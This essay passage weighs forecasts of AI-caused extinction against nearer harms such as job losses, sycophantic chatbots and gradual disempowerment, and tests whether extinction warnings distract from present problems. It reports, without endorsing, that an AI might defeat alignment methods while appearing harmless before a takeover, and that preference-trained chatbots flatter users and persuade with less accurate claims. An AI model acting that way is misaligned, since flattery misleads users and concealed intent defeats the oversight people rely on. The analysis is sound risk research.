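or 2.6%. This is an estimate of takeover, since it includes futures in which people lose power but survive. The reviewer gives a further 8% or so to other ways that people might use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. He calls himself a "rosy optimist" by the standards of people who study the subject, and still thinks that a one-in-forty chance of losing the world is insane.

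He argues that near-certainty requires great confidence at every step. Someone who gave each of the five steps a 90% chance would reach an overall probability of only 59%, and at 80% each it would be about 33%.

Critics of this method say that splitting an event into many stages makes the estimate too low. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at 2%. Trump won. A candidate who survives the first three stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start, so his chances at the fourth should go up, but people rarely raise their estimates enough. They also hesitate to give any one stage a 95% chance, and they leave out other routes to the same result.

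All of this could apply to the 2.6%. If ordinary training had failed to align a superintelligence, the problem would probably be harder than the reviewer had thought, which would make it more likely that better methods fail too. An AI clever enough to defeat those methods might also avoid alarming anyone. Raising the three middle steps by 20 percentage points each gives

0.90 × 0.50 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.80 ≈ 0.108

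which is four times as high, although no single change looks dramatic.

The reviewer replies that he has already allowed for this, because he chose each number assuming the earlier safeguards had failed. That is the right method, and unlike a single guess, it also shows that he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about alignment. He thinks ordinary training has a 70% chance of being enough, and he reads them as putting that chance at roughly zero.

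But the answer can also depend on which outcome a forecaster breaks into steps. Suppose someone believes that humanity will survive only if five separate things go right, and gives each an 80% chance. Survival then has a 33% chance, and doom 67%. This pessimist assumes that any one of several failures can kill people, while the reviewer assumes that any one of several safeguards can save them. Multiplication works equally well with either assumption, so it can't show which is right.

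The reviewer also notes that doubt about one's own reasoning usually raises a low estimate more than it lowers it. If he were 90% confident in his chain and thought there was a 10% chance that Yudkowsky's 95% was right, his overall estimate would be

0.90 × 0.026 + 0.10 × 0.95 ≈ 0.118

or about 12%. Nearly all of that comes from the possibility that Yudkowsky is right, so the careful work on the five steps hardly affects it.

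### How much of the risk comes from resources?

The same arithmetic can give a rough idea of how much the resource argument contributes to a person's p(doom). Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, puts the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at about 35%. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt's estimates that, after a takeover, there would be a 15% chance that industrial expansion kills everyone and a 25% chance of extinction from all causes.

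| Outcome | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | | 35% |
| Takeover, then extinction from any cause | 0.35 × 0.25 | About 9% |
| Takeover, then extinction from industrial expansion | 0.35 × 0.15 | About 5% |

On these figures, extinction through industrial expansion makes up about a seventh of the chance of takeover. The raw-material forecast would account for a smaller share, because the 5% also includes deaths from heat and pollution. If a fifth of that 5% came from an AI taking people's land, sunlight or bodies to use them, the chance of disassembly would be about 1%. The fifth is only an illustration, since neither Greenblatt nor Shlegeris has estimated that share.

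Someone who accepted the reviewer's 2.6% instead would get a chance of about 0.4% that industrial expansion kills everyone, or one in 250.

The share is small because Greenblatt thinks that even a slight reason to spare people would probably be enough. Without his allowance for payments from aliens or simulators, the chance that the expansion kills a large fraction of humanity rises to about 70%, as the previous section showed. With a 35% chance of takeover, the overall chance is about 25%. Environmental effects and the demand for resources would then account for most of the danger. So two people could both put p(doom) at 35% and still disagree about whether the argument over resources matters.

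### Can anyone check these numbers?

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Nobody can check calibration on human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be alive afterward to compare the forecasts with the outcome.

Survival would tell us surprisingly little. Suppose you cannot decide between Hubinger's figure, which we can treat as exactly 10% for the next decade, and somebody else's figure of 0.1%. You think each is equally likely to be right. If everyone is still alive in 2036, the first forecast gave that result a 90% chance and the second gave it 99.9%. Your confidence in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50% to

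0.9 / (0.9 + 0.999) ≈ 0.47

or 47%. A forecaster who had given extinction a 95% chance in the same decade would do much worse, and your confidence in that figure would fall from 50% to about 5%. But this test can't be applied to Yudkowsky and Soares until somebody builds a superintelligence, because their forecast depends on that and has no date.

The wording of a question can affect forecasts more than the forecasters' expertise does. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published a comparison of two ways to ask about human extinction from any cause by 2100. The median answer was 5% when people gave a percentage, but roughly one in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower, when they gave odds in the form "one in X". Many of those who said 5% evidently meant only that extinction was unlikely. AI researchers may be more careful with numbers, but a median of 5% in a survey of them could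 partly reflect the same habit of using a low percentage to mean "unlikely".

AI Impacts accepts that its respondents' forecasts are probably not very reliable, but argues that they are still useful because governments have to act on somebody's guesses about AI, and because the surveys disprove the idea that nobody in the field is worried. The second reason is stronger. The surveys show quite well what AI researchers believe, and a belief that so many of them share deserves investigation, but the probability they give could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

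Forecasters can at least build a track record on related questions that will have answers. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey gave a 62% chance of an AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies about a 31% chance by then. They also expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI in 2026 to reach $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. Someone who does well on such questions probably understands how fast AI is improving and how much harm it does, but it is less clear that they could judge what a superintelligence would want.

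Even these questions can be hard to score. The experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count, because Anthropic had already released the models.

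## How does it compare with forecasts about jobs, chatbots and slower change?

Most forecasts about AI do not involve a takeover, and some have already begun to come true. In *Five Worlds of AI*, a blog post from April 2023, the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak described five possible futures without saying how likely each was.

| Future | What happens |
|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | AI runs out of steam or costs too much to use widely, and disappoints people |
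| Futurama | AI matters as much as the industrial revolution, remains a tool, and does mostly good |
| AI-Dystopia | The technology is much the same, but it brings mass surveillance, job losses and riches for a small elite |
| Singularia | AIs improve themselves without human help and treat people well |
| Paperclipalypse | AIs improve themselves without human help, and people die out because the AIs are hostile or indifferent |

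Disassembly is one version of Paperclipalypse, which also covers AIs that kill people for other reasons.

Events have made the AI-Fizzle future less likely. In September 2025 Aaronson wrote that AI almost certainly could not write a whole research paper in his field but could help an expert who was stuck (quoted in Willison, 2025). Eight months later an OpenAI model solved a geometry problem that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. Aaronson reported the news in a post titled *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*.

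However, LessWrong's *ai fizzle* defines this future as one in which AI changes civilisation less than the industrial or computer revolution did. AI could prove any number of theorems and still have a smaller effect than those revolutions if it cost too much or governments blocked it. Aaronson and Barak themselves asked whether AI might fizzle "by political fiat". Cameron (2026) reports in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* that 40 of 41 recent local US ballot measures on data centres went against building them. So a fizzle for technical reasons now looks unlikely, but a political one is still possible.

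Events so far give less evidence for choosing among the other four scenarios. Aaronson and Barak note that people might disagree about whether a given world is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. Singularia and Paperclipalypse differ mainly in how superintelligent AIs treat people, and no such AIs exist yet. An undated snapshot of the Metaculus forecasting question *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) gives Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%, which leaves about a quarter for everything else. Forecasters have little reason to bet on Paperclipalypse, since they would not be alive to receive points for being right.

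In the comments under the post, Yudkowsky repeated his point that a few open-ended goals among thousands would be enough to cause a Paperclipalypse. Barak replied that a thousand such goals are no more plausible than one. He wrote that most people would recoil from any goal that meant using up the Earth, and that humanity has come to care more about preserving other species. He also argued that an AI unsure of the future should not destroy what it might later need, which is similar to an argument in Chakrabarti's letter. That is a reason for an AI to keep some people, but a weaker reason to leave eight billion of them in control of the planet.

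### Chatbots that please people

Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, and people often prefer to hear that they are right. Chatbots also offer company. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) points out that an AI can readily supply limitless affection and patience, which most people cannot easily get from each other, and that a growing number of people describe AI models as close friends.

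*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use a chatbot for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group combined one of three kinds of chatbot (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with one of three kinds of conversation (personal, impersonal or whatever the person liked).

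At first the voice versions seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. This last result is the most quoted but also the weakest. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random, but people chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the other way round. The experiment also had no group that went without a chatbot.

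There is better evidence that flattery does harm. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 AI models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. The paper also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot. Those who got flattering answers became surer they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers more highly and were more willing to use the chatbot again, which gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery. The experiments measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later reconciled.

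False information can come from a similar conflict between what works and what is true. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and found that the methods that made a model more persuasive also tended to make its claims less accurate. A person who believes a false answer has no reason to complain, so companies may never hear about many such errors.

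These harms can happen without a takeover or superintelligence. They do support one step in the argument for disassembly, that training can reward something other than what developers wanted. But a chatbot that flatters people too much is very different from one that gives their survival no weight.

### Jobs

If AI does a task as well as a person for less money, employers have a reason to stop paying the person. So far, the effect on total employment in the United States is hard to see. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reports that forecasters had expected employers to add 90,000 jobs that month, and that unemployment was 4%. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, attributes the fall in unemployment to about 178,000 people leaving the labour force. The unemployment rate leaves out people who have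 given up looking for work, so it could stay low even if AI led many people to give up.

Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI from May 2023 to October 2026, or about 5,000 a month (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). The count misses jobs that companies never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. It may also include layoffs that companies would have made anyway, since AI can be a more flattering explanation than weak sales.

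Monthly counts of job cuts blamed on AI vary widely. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, recorded 38,579 in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. Goldman estimates that there are 319,000 more construction jobs linked to data centres than the normal trend would predict, though that work ends when the buildings are finished.

A survey of workers suggests a much larger effect. The sociologist Jeffrey Dixon had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,250 American workers whether they had lost a job to AI since 2023, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). About 3% said yes, while about 9% said AI had helped them get a promotion or otherwise advance. If 3% held for the whole workforce of about 167 million, AI would have displaced five million people, 24 times Goldman's count. But 3% of the sample is only about 38 people, and workers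 may not know why they lost their jobs.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns young people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used records from the payroll company ADP. It found that among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, fell by 16% relative to less exposed ones, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The researchers revised the paper in August 2026, and 冷眸 (2026) describes the new results in *年轻人的困境，不只是“更难找工作”*, an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. On the revised measure, the gap for young workers grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, mainly because companies hired fewer of them.

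The 19% figure compares two groups of young people. It is not the share of young workers who lost their jobs to AI, and the researchers warn that it does not establish a cause. Part of the gap began to open before generative AI was widely used, and the gap is smaller once they account for education.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026, even when they added people who said they wanted a job but did not count as unemployed. This finding and the gap in the payroll records can both be true, because a graduate who cannot find work as a programmer and becomes a teacher would add to the gap but would not be unemployed.

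Goldman expects more disruption later. It forecasts that AI will eventually displace up to 9% of workers and that slower hiring will reduce employment by a further 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*). The bank's economist Joseph Briggs found that automation has mostly replaced workers during recessions. The share of Americans in routine jobs such as clerical work held steady while the economy grew, fell sharply in each downturn, and did not recover.

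If Briggs is right, a year with few layoffs is weak evidence that AI will not replace many workers. A recession in which occupations exposed to AI lost no more jobs than others would be much stronger evidence. The harm to displaced workers can also last. Goldman found that people who lose jobs exposed to AI take about five weeks longer to find another, and that those aged 35 and over suffer most (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar*).

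### AI as normal technology

Some researchers expect AI to change almost everything, but only as fast as people and organisations can adapt. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect large effects.

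They treat inventing new AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Each takes time, so they expect the largest economic effects to take decades. They also expect people to remain in control, with more and more jobs consisting of supervising AI. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea.

Kapoor and Narayanan updated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani. The three expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they see a widening gap between tasks where a computer can check the answer and open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents write research papers, and expert reviewers rejected the papers.

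They use medicine to explain why ability alone is not enough. AI might greatly speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years. They then ask how to make trials faster, and complain that people who expect superintelligence ignore such bottlenecks while defenders of the status quo treat them as fixed.

Business surveys partly support their view. Four years after ChatGPT appeared, about three-quarters of US workplaces still don't use AI. But adoption is 2.3 percentage points higher than businesses predicted six months earlier, so businesses sometimes adopt AI faster than they expect.

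If AI is a normal technology, premise 1 of the argument for disassembly fails, because no AI gains the power to overcome humanity. But the bottlenecks behind this view are mostly human. An AI-run industry would not need to persuade a hospital board or wait for patients to finish a trial, though it would still have to mine copper and build power stations. So Narayanan and Kapoor have good reasons to expect slow change while people are in charge, but these reasons apply much less to how fast an AI could act after a takeover.

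### Losing influence without an attack

Kulveit and his colleagues think people could lose control of their future even if no AI ever attacks them. In their view, economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Wages make up about 60% of US economic output, and consumer spending about 70%. A company sells coffee to people because they have money, and most of them earn it by working. Governments need people to pay taxes and serve as soldiers and officials, so even a dictator has to keep enough of them content.

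AI could remove this dependence one job at a time. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and a country that kept human officers might fear a rival with faster machines. Kulveit and his colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which can listen less to their citizens because they do not rely on taxing them.

Fixing one part of the problem could make another worse. If a government taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, people could still buy coffee. But the government would no longer depend on its people, who would rely on it for their income.

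In the milder version of this forecast, people are rich but have little say in what happens. In the more extreme version, AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials until many can no longer afford food. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could plausibly end in extinction. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar route, in which job losses leave people unable to meet their basic needs, and classifies it as an unintentional risk that involves many AIs.

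In the extreme version, AI systems would buy up and use the resources that people need to live, even though nobody had seized power and each AI might be doing just what its owner asked. No individual AI would need an open-ended goal, because competition between companies could produce the same endless demand for resources. Solving alignment might not prevent this, since aligned AIs could still take part.

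People are unlikely to accept all of this quietly, however. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who lose their jobs could interrupt that progress, and the ballots on data centres suggest that many would like to. Kulveit and his colleagues argue that companies would use their growing wealth to shape politics and public opinion. Both could happen, and which prevails may depend on timing, because voters have much more power to stop things while governments still need them.

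The evidence for this forecast is mostly an argument about incentives, supported by history. The share of US output that goes to workers has changed little for more than a century, even with the arrival of electricity and computers. Kulveit and his colleagues suggest watching that share, along with AI's share of the economy and the proportion of major business decisions that AI makes. If workers' share held steady after AI could do most jobs, the forecast would look much weaker.

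### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast | Mechanism | Time scale | Severity | What could count against it early | What it shares with disassembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful chatbots | Training rewards answers that please people | Already happening | Mild for most people, serious for some | Long randomised trials that find no lasting harm | Training can produce behaviour nobody intended |
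| Job losses | AI does the same work for less money | Now and over the next decade or so | Up to 9% of workers displaced, on Goldman's forecast | A recession in which exposed occupations do no worse than others | AI can replace human workers |
| Normal technology | Organisations adopt AI slowly and people keep control | Decades | Similar to past technologies, including inequality | AI that does open-ended research well and gains authority quickly | Very little, since it rejects premise 1 |
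| Gradual disempowerment | Economies and states stop needing people | No fixed date, but probably years after AI can do most jobs | From loss of influence to extinction | Workers' share of income stays high after AI can do most jobs | AI can run an economy and competes with people for resources |
| Disassembly | AI takes power and uses what people live on | Years to decades after a takeover | Extinction | Capable AIs that reliably leave spare resources alone, though this would be weak evidence | All four premises |

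Several of these forecasts could come true one after another. Companies might replace workers for ordinary commercial reasons and thereby give AI the factories and authority it would need to take over, as happens in *AI 2027*. The disassembly forecast is unusually hard to test in advance, because an AI that planned to take over would try to look harmless. Forecasts about jobs, by contrast, can be checked against new evidence every month.

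### A small chance of extinction against a likely, limited harm

One way to decide whether to worry more about a probable harm or a much larger but unlikely one is to compare their expected losses. The expected loss is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

Suppose that AI displaces 300 million workers worldwide, roughly what Goldman's 9% would mean if it applied to every country. Suppose too that this is 90% likely, and that losing a job is as bad as losing one year of good life. The expected loss is

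0.9 × 300 million × 1 = 270 million years

Extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of eight billion people, or 320 billion years in all. It has the same expected loss as the job losses when its probability is

270 million / 320 billion ≈ 0.00084

or about one in 1,200. At 1%, the figure that illustrated the chance of disassembly in the previous section, extinction has about 12 times the expected loss. If losing a job were as bad as losing five years of life, it would have only about twice as much.

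The larger expected loss is not always the one to act on first, because it may be harder to prevent. An action to reduce the risk is worth taking when

p × r × L > C

where p is the probability of extinction, r is the share of that risk the action removes, L is the loss if extinction happens, and C is the cost of the action. The table shows the left-hand side for a slowdown in AI development that removes a tenth of the risk. The last column adds 100 billion future people who would each live for 70 years, and counts a year of their lives as a tenth of a year for someone alive today.

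| Chance of extinction | Years saved, counting people alive now | Years saved, with some weight on future people |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.2 billion | 10.2 billion |
| 1% | 320 million | 1.02 billion |
| 0.1% | 32 million | 102 million |
| One in a million | 32,000 | 102,000 |

A slowdown would also delay new medicines and other benefits. If that delay were as bad as taking a week of good life from everyone alive, the loss would be about 154 million years, and the slowdown would be worth it at a 1% chance of extinction. If the delay were as bad as taking a month from everyone, or 667 million years, the slowdown would be worth it at 1% only with some weight on future people. At a 0.1% chance, it would not be worth losing even a week in either column. If future people counted in full, however, it would save 732 million years, so it would be worth losing a month.

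The value of r matters just as much but gets less attention. Aaronson and Barak suspected that ordinary regulation could delay a Paperclipalypse by a few years at most. If the slowdown removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, every figure in the table would be a tenth as large, and at 1% the slowdown would no longer be worth a week. A retraining programme that prevented half of the harm from job losses would save 135 million years, more than the slowdown would save at 0.1% but less than at 1%.

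These figures may also understate the harm from drastic measures against superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that such measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be normal technology. They worry about concentrated power and prefer measures that make society more resilient to many kinds of harm. The formula counts only extinction, so it undervalues measures that reduce several risks at once.

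### The trouble with tiny probabilities

If enough people could live in the future, almost any probability of extinction can outweigh everything else. Bostrom has estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives. If each lasted 70 years and counted as much as a life today, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing them would be an expected loss of 700 million years of life, more than the near-certain loss of 300 million jobs.

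Many people think the reasoning has gone wrong by this point. Yudkowsky himself named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. In his example, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an enormous number of people if he doesn't get it. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number so large that the expected loss exceeds five dollars. Anyone who decided only by multiplying the probability of the harm by its size would have to pay every stranger who tried this.

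Tiny probabilities also make it hard to tell whether an action helps. A slowdown might have a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction and a similar chance of causing it, for example by letting a careless company overtake a careful one. Nobody can estimate either chance well enough to know which is larger. If the chance of extinction were 10%, research could more plausibly show whether a slowdown raised or lowered it.

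The estimates may be little more than noise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison, changing the format of a question moved the median estimate of extinction from 5% to about one in 15 million. At 5%, a slowdown that removed a tenth of the risk would save 1.6 billion years of life, but at one in 15 million it would save about 2,000. Careful calculation adds very little when the estimates depend this much on the format of the question.

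One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a thousand. People do this every day when they cross a road. But which risks they ignore depends on how they divide them up. Someone who faced a thousand independent dangers, each just under the threshold, would ignore them all and have about a 63% chance of meeting at least one. Forecasters could ignore AI risk in the same way if they split it into enough different ways of dying.

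According to a summary of *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative risk", meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project rejects the idea that such risks should therefore get a lower priority, and it has the stronger argument when the possible risk is large. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 2%, it is sensible to use 1%, and homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year. But insurers can set prices from records of past fires, and no such records exist for disassembly, so the 1% is a much weaker guide to how much anyone should spend to prevent it.

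## Does attention to extinction draw attention away from nearer harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction do damage, whether or not they are true, by drawing attention away from the harms AI is already causing. In 2023 the editors of the journal *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* (2024) quotes their editorial and disputes it. The linguist Emily Bender is more concerned about privacy, the environmental impact of data centres and the effect of chatbots on mental health, according to Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality*.

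### Who gains from the warnings?

Alexander describes and rejects three common accusations against AI companies. One is that their warnings of extinction are advertising, since an AI clever enough to kill everyone must be clever enough to help run a business. Another is that the companies want newspapers to write about extinction instead of plagiarism and water use. The most popular is that they want the government to decide that only a few large firms can be trusted with AI, which would shut out everyone else.

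In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues, without alleging a deliberate plot, that technology companies have spent years presenting their staff as geniuses whose work nobody else can understand, and now seem to believe it themselves. As a result, he says, journalists treat a researcher who can train a model as an authority on whether it will end the world. Ball was dismayed by how few journalists questioned that authority after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026.

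In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) mostly blames the people who give the warnings. He thinks a decade of these warnings has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" each time they hear one. He accepts that many people at the companies believe what they say. Pinker's open letter to Alexander appeared under a similar complaint, that "doomerism may be counterproductive".

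Alexander's main new evidence against a plot is that company leaders were worried before they had companies. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, took part in a long debate about strategy with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013. At the time, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI existed, and Amodei did not work in technology. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared companies would race each other and neglect safety.

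The worried outsiders he points to include Yoshua Bengio, who had no job at a major AI company and began campaigning in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton is a weaker example, because he worked at Google until he left that year to speak freely. Yann LeCun, who isn't worried, runs a $3 billion AI company.

Marcus could be right even if the warnings were sincere, because an investor could still hear them as good news about the product. But he offers no evidence that the warnings brought in the money, and the models' continued improvement gave investors another good reason to invest.

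The accusation about regulation fits badly with how people in the industry have spent their money. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes new political groups that aimed to elect legislators who would avoid regulating AI. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that well-funded groups favouring faster development gained little from their spending. An individual company could still want rules that its rivals oppose.

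### An experiment with 10,800 people

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, used three online experiments in 2024 to test whether attention to extinction distracts people from nearer harms. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody took part in more than one experiment.

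Each participant belonged to one of four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second read five about AI's immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines came from real news stories, which ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they differed in content but not in tone.

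Participants then rated several possible effects of AI, including extinction-level disasters and immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. In February they rated how capable AI was of causing each one. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up two judgements, so in May they asked separately how likely each effect was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In June they asked all three questions.

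The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing an existential disaster, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group.

| Rating of immediate harms | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
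| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Size of the impact (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If attention to extinction crowded out other worries, these numbers should be negative. Only one is, and most are too small to distinguish from chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. That many tests will produce some striking results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only the rise of 0.18 in February was still clearly more than chance.

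The fall of 0.42 in May deserves more attention than the paper's title suggests. It narrowly missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger. The published figures imply that the true effect in June was probably between a fall of about 0.2 points and a rise of about 0.4. So a drop as large as May's looks unlikely, but the experiment could easily have missed a drop of 0.1.

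Participants were also more worried about immediate harms to begin with. In every group in June, they thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes from this study that the distraction claim "simply is not true", which is too strong a conclusion. Five headlines are very little exposure compared with years of news, and participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about one without worrying less about another. Editors and legislators do have to choose, because a front page has limited space and a committee that spends a day on superintelligence has one day less for everything else.

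### Legislators, funders and newsrooms

Events in 2023 offer a rough test outside the laboratory. That spring, hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war, and the subject suddenly made headlines. If attention to extinction had crowded out nearer harms, we would expect governments to have neglected those harms afterwards.

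The American government still addressed nearer harms in 2023. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more extreme dangers, and members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes and workers' rights. The best evidence for critics who say that extinction draws attention away from such harms comes from Britain, where the government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November. Three of the summit's four discussions of risks covered subjects related to extinction. The government said that other international bodies were already working on bias and misinformation.

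Some funders gave more to groups that work on present harms. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, almost four times as much per year. This is only one funder and one group, and the new grant might have been even larger without the talk of extinction.

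There is less evidence about newsrooms. Trippenbach and colleagues studied online searches, which are at best an indirect measure of what people read. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots. So few people looked up extinction that it can hardly have used up the public's attention. Counting news stories about each kind of harm before and after a burst of extinction warnings would be a better test of how editors respond.

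### What the public worries about

By September 2026, many more people were paying attention. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But when asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own.

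In the same poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share had been almost the same in March, before Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed it. The warnings do not seem to have made people more or less worried about everyday harms.

People rate the two kinds of concern almost equally as government priorities. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that about as many said the same about protecting workers. Only about half gave promoting innovation that much importance.

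Fear of extinction is becoming more partisan. In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned, compared with 44% of conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

People can worry about something without caring about it more than other problems. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June. In that poll, 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who expected extinction ranked other issues higher. Perhaps they didn't fully believe their answer, or saw nothing a politician could do about it.

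### Votes and laws

The midterm elections of November 2026, held eight weeks after Coxon's resignation, are a good place to check whether extinction had pushed other worries aside. Candidates campaigned mostly on nearer harms, including job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races in which Democrats ran advertisements about AI or large technology companies, compared with two such advertisements between 2020 and 2024. The most common theme was that data centres and technology companies raised the cost of living or corrupted politics. Some candidates warned about AI's dangers more generally.

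Tech Oversight campaigns against the big technology companies and wants to show that its message works, but the winners' speeches give the same impression. In Ohio, Senator-elect Sherrod Brown told his supporters, "I do not work for data centers", one of several such lines collected in *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech* (Hendrix, 2026).

It is less clear that AI decided many votes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reports that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the next day favoured faster adoption of AI. We would also need to know how many of the Republicans who kept their seats shared that view to judge whether it hurt those who lost. Mills's *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026) reports that a Republican pollster found AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%. But voters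 in the same research put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

Mills also quotes Andrew Mamo, an adviser to several campaigns, who found that voters weren't angry about any one effect of AI but felt that the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control". The law professor Nathaniel Persily thought that AI executives' public warnings about job losses and other risks had reinforced this anxiety. If so, fear of extinction and resentment of data centres may strengthen each other, which is the opposite of what we would expect if one distracted from the other.

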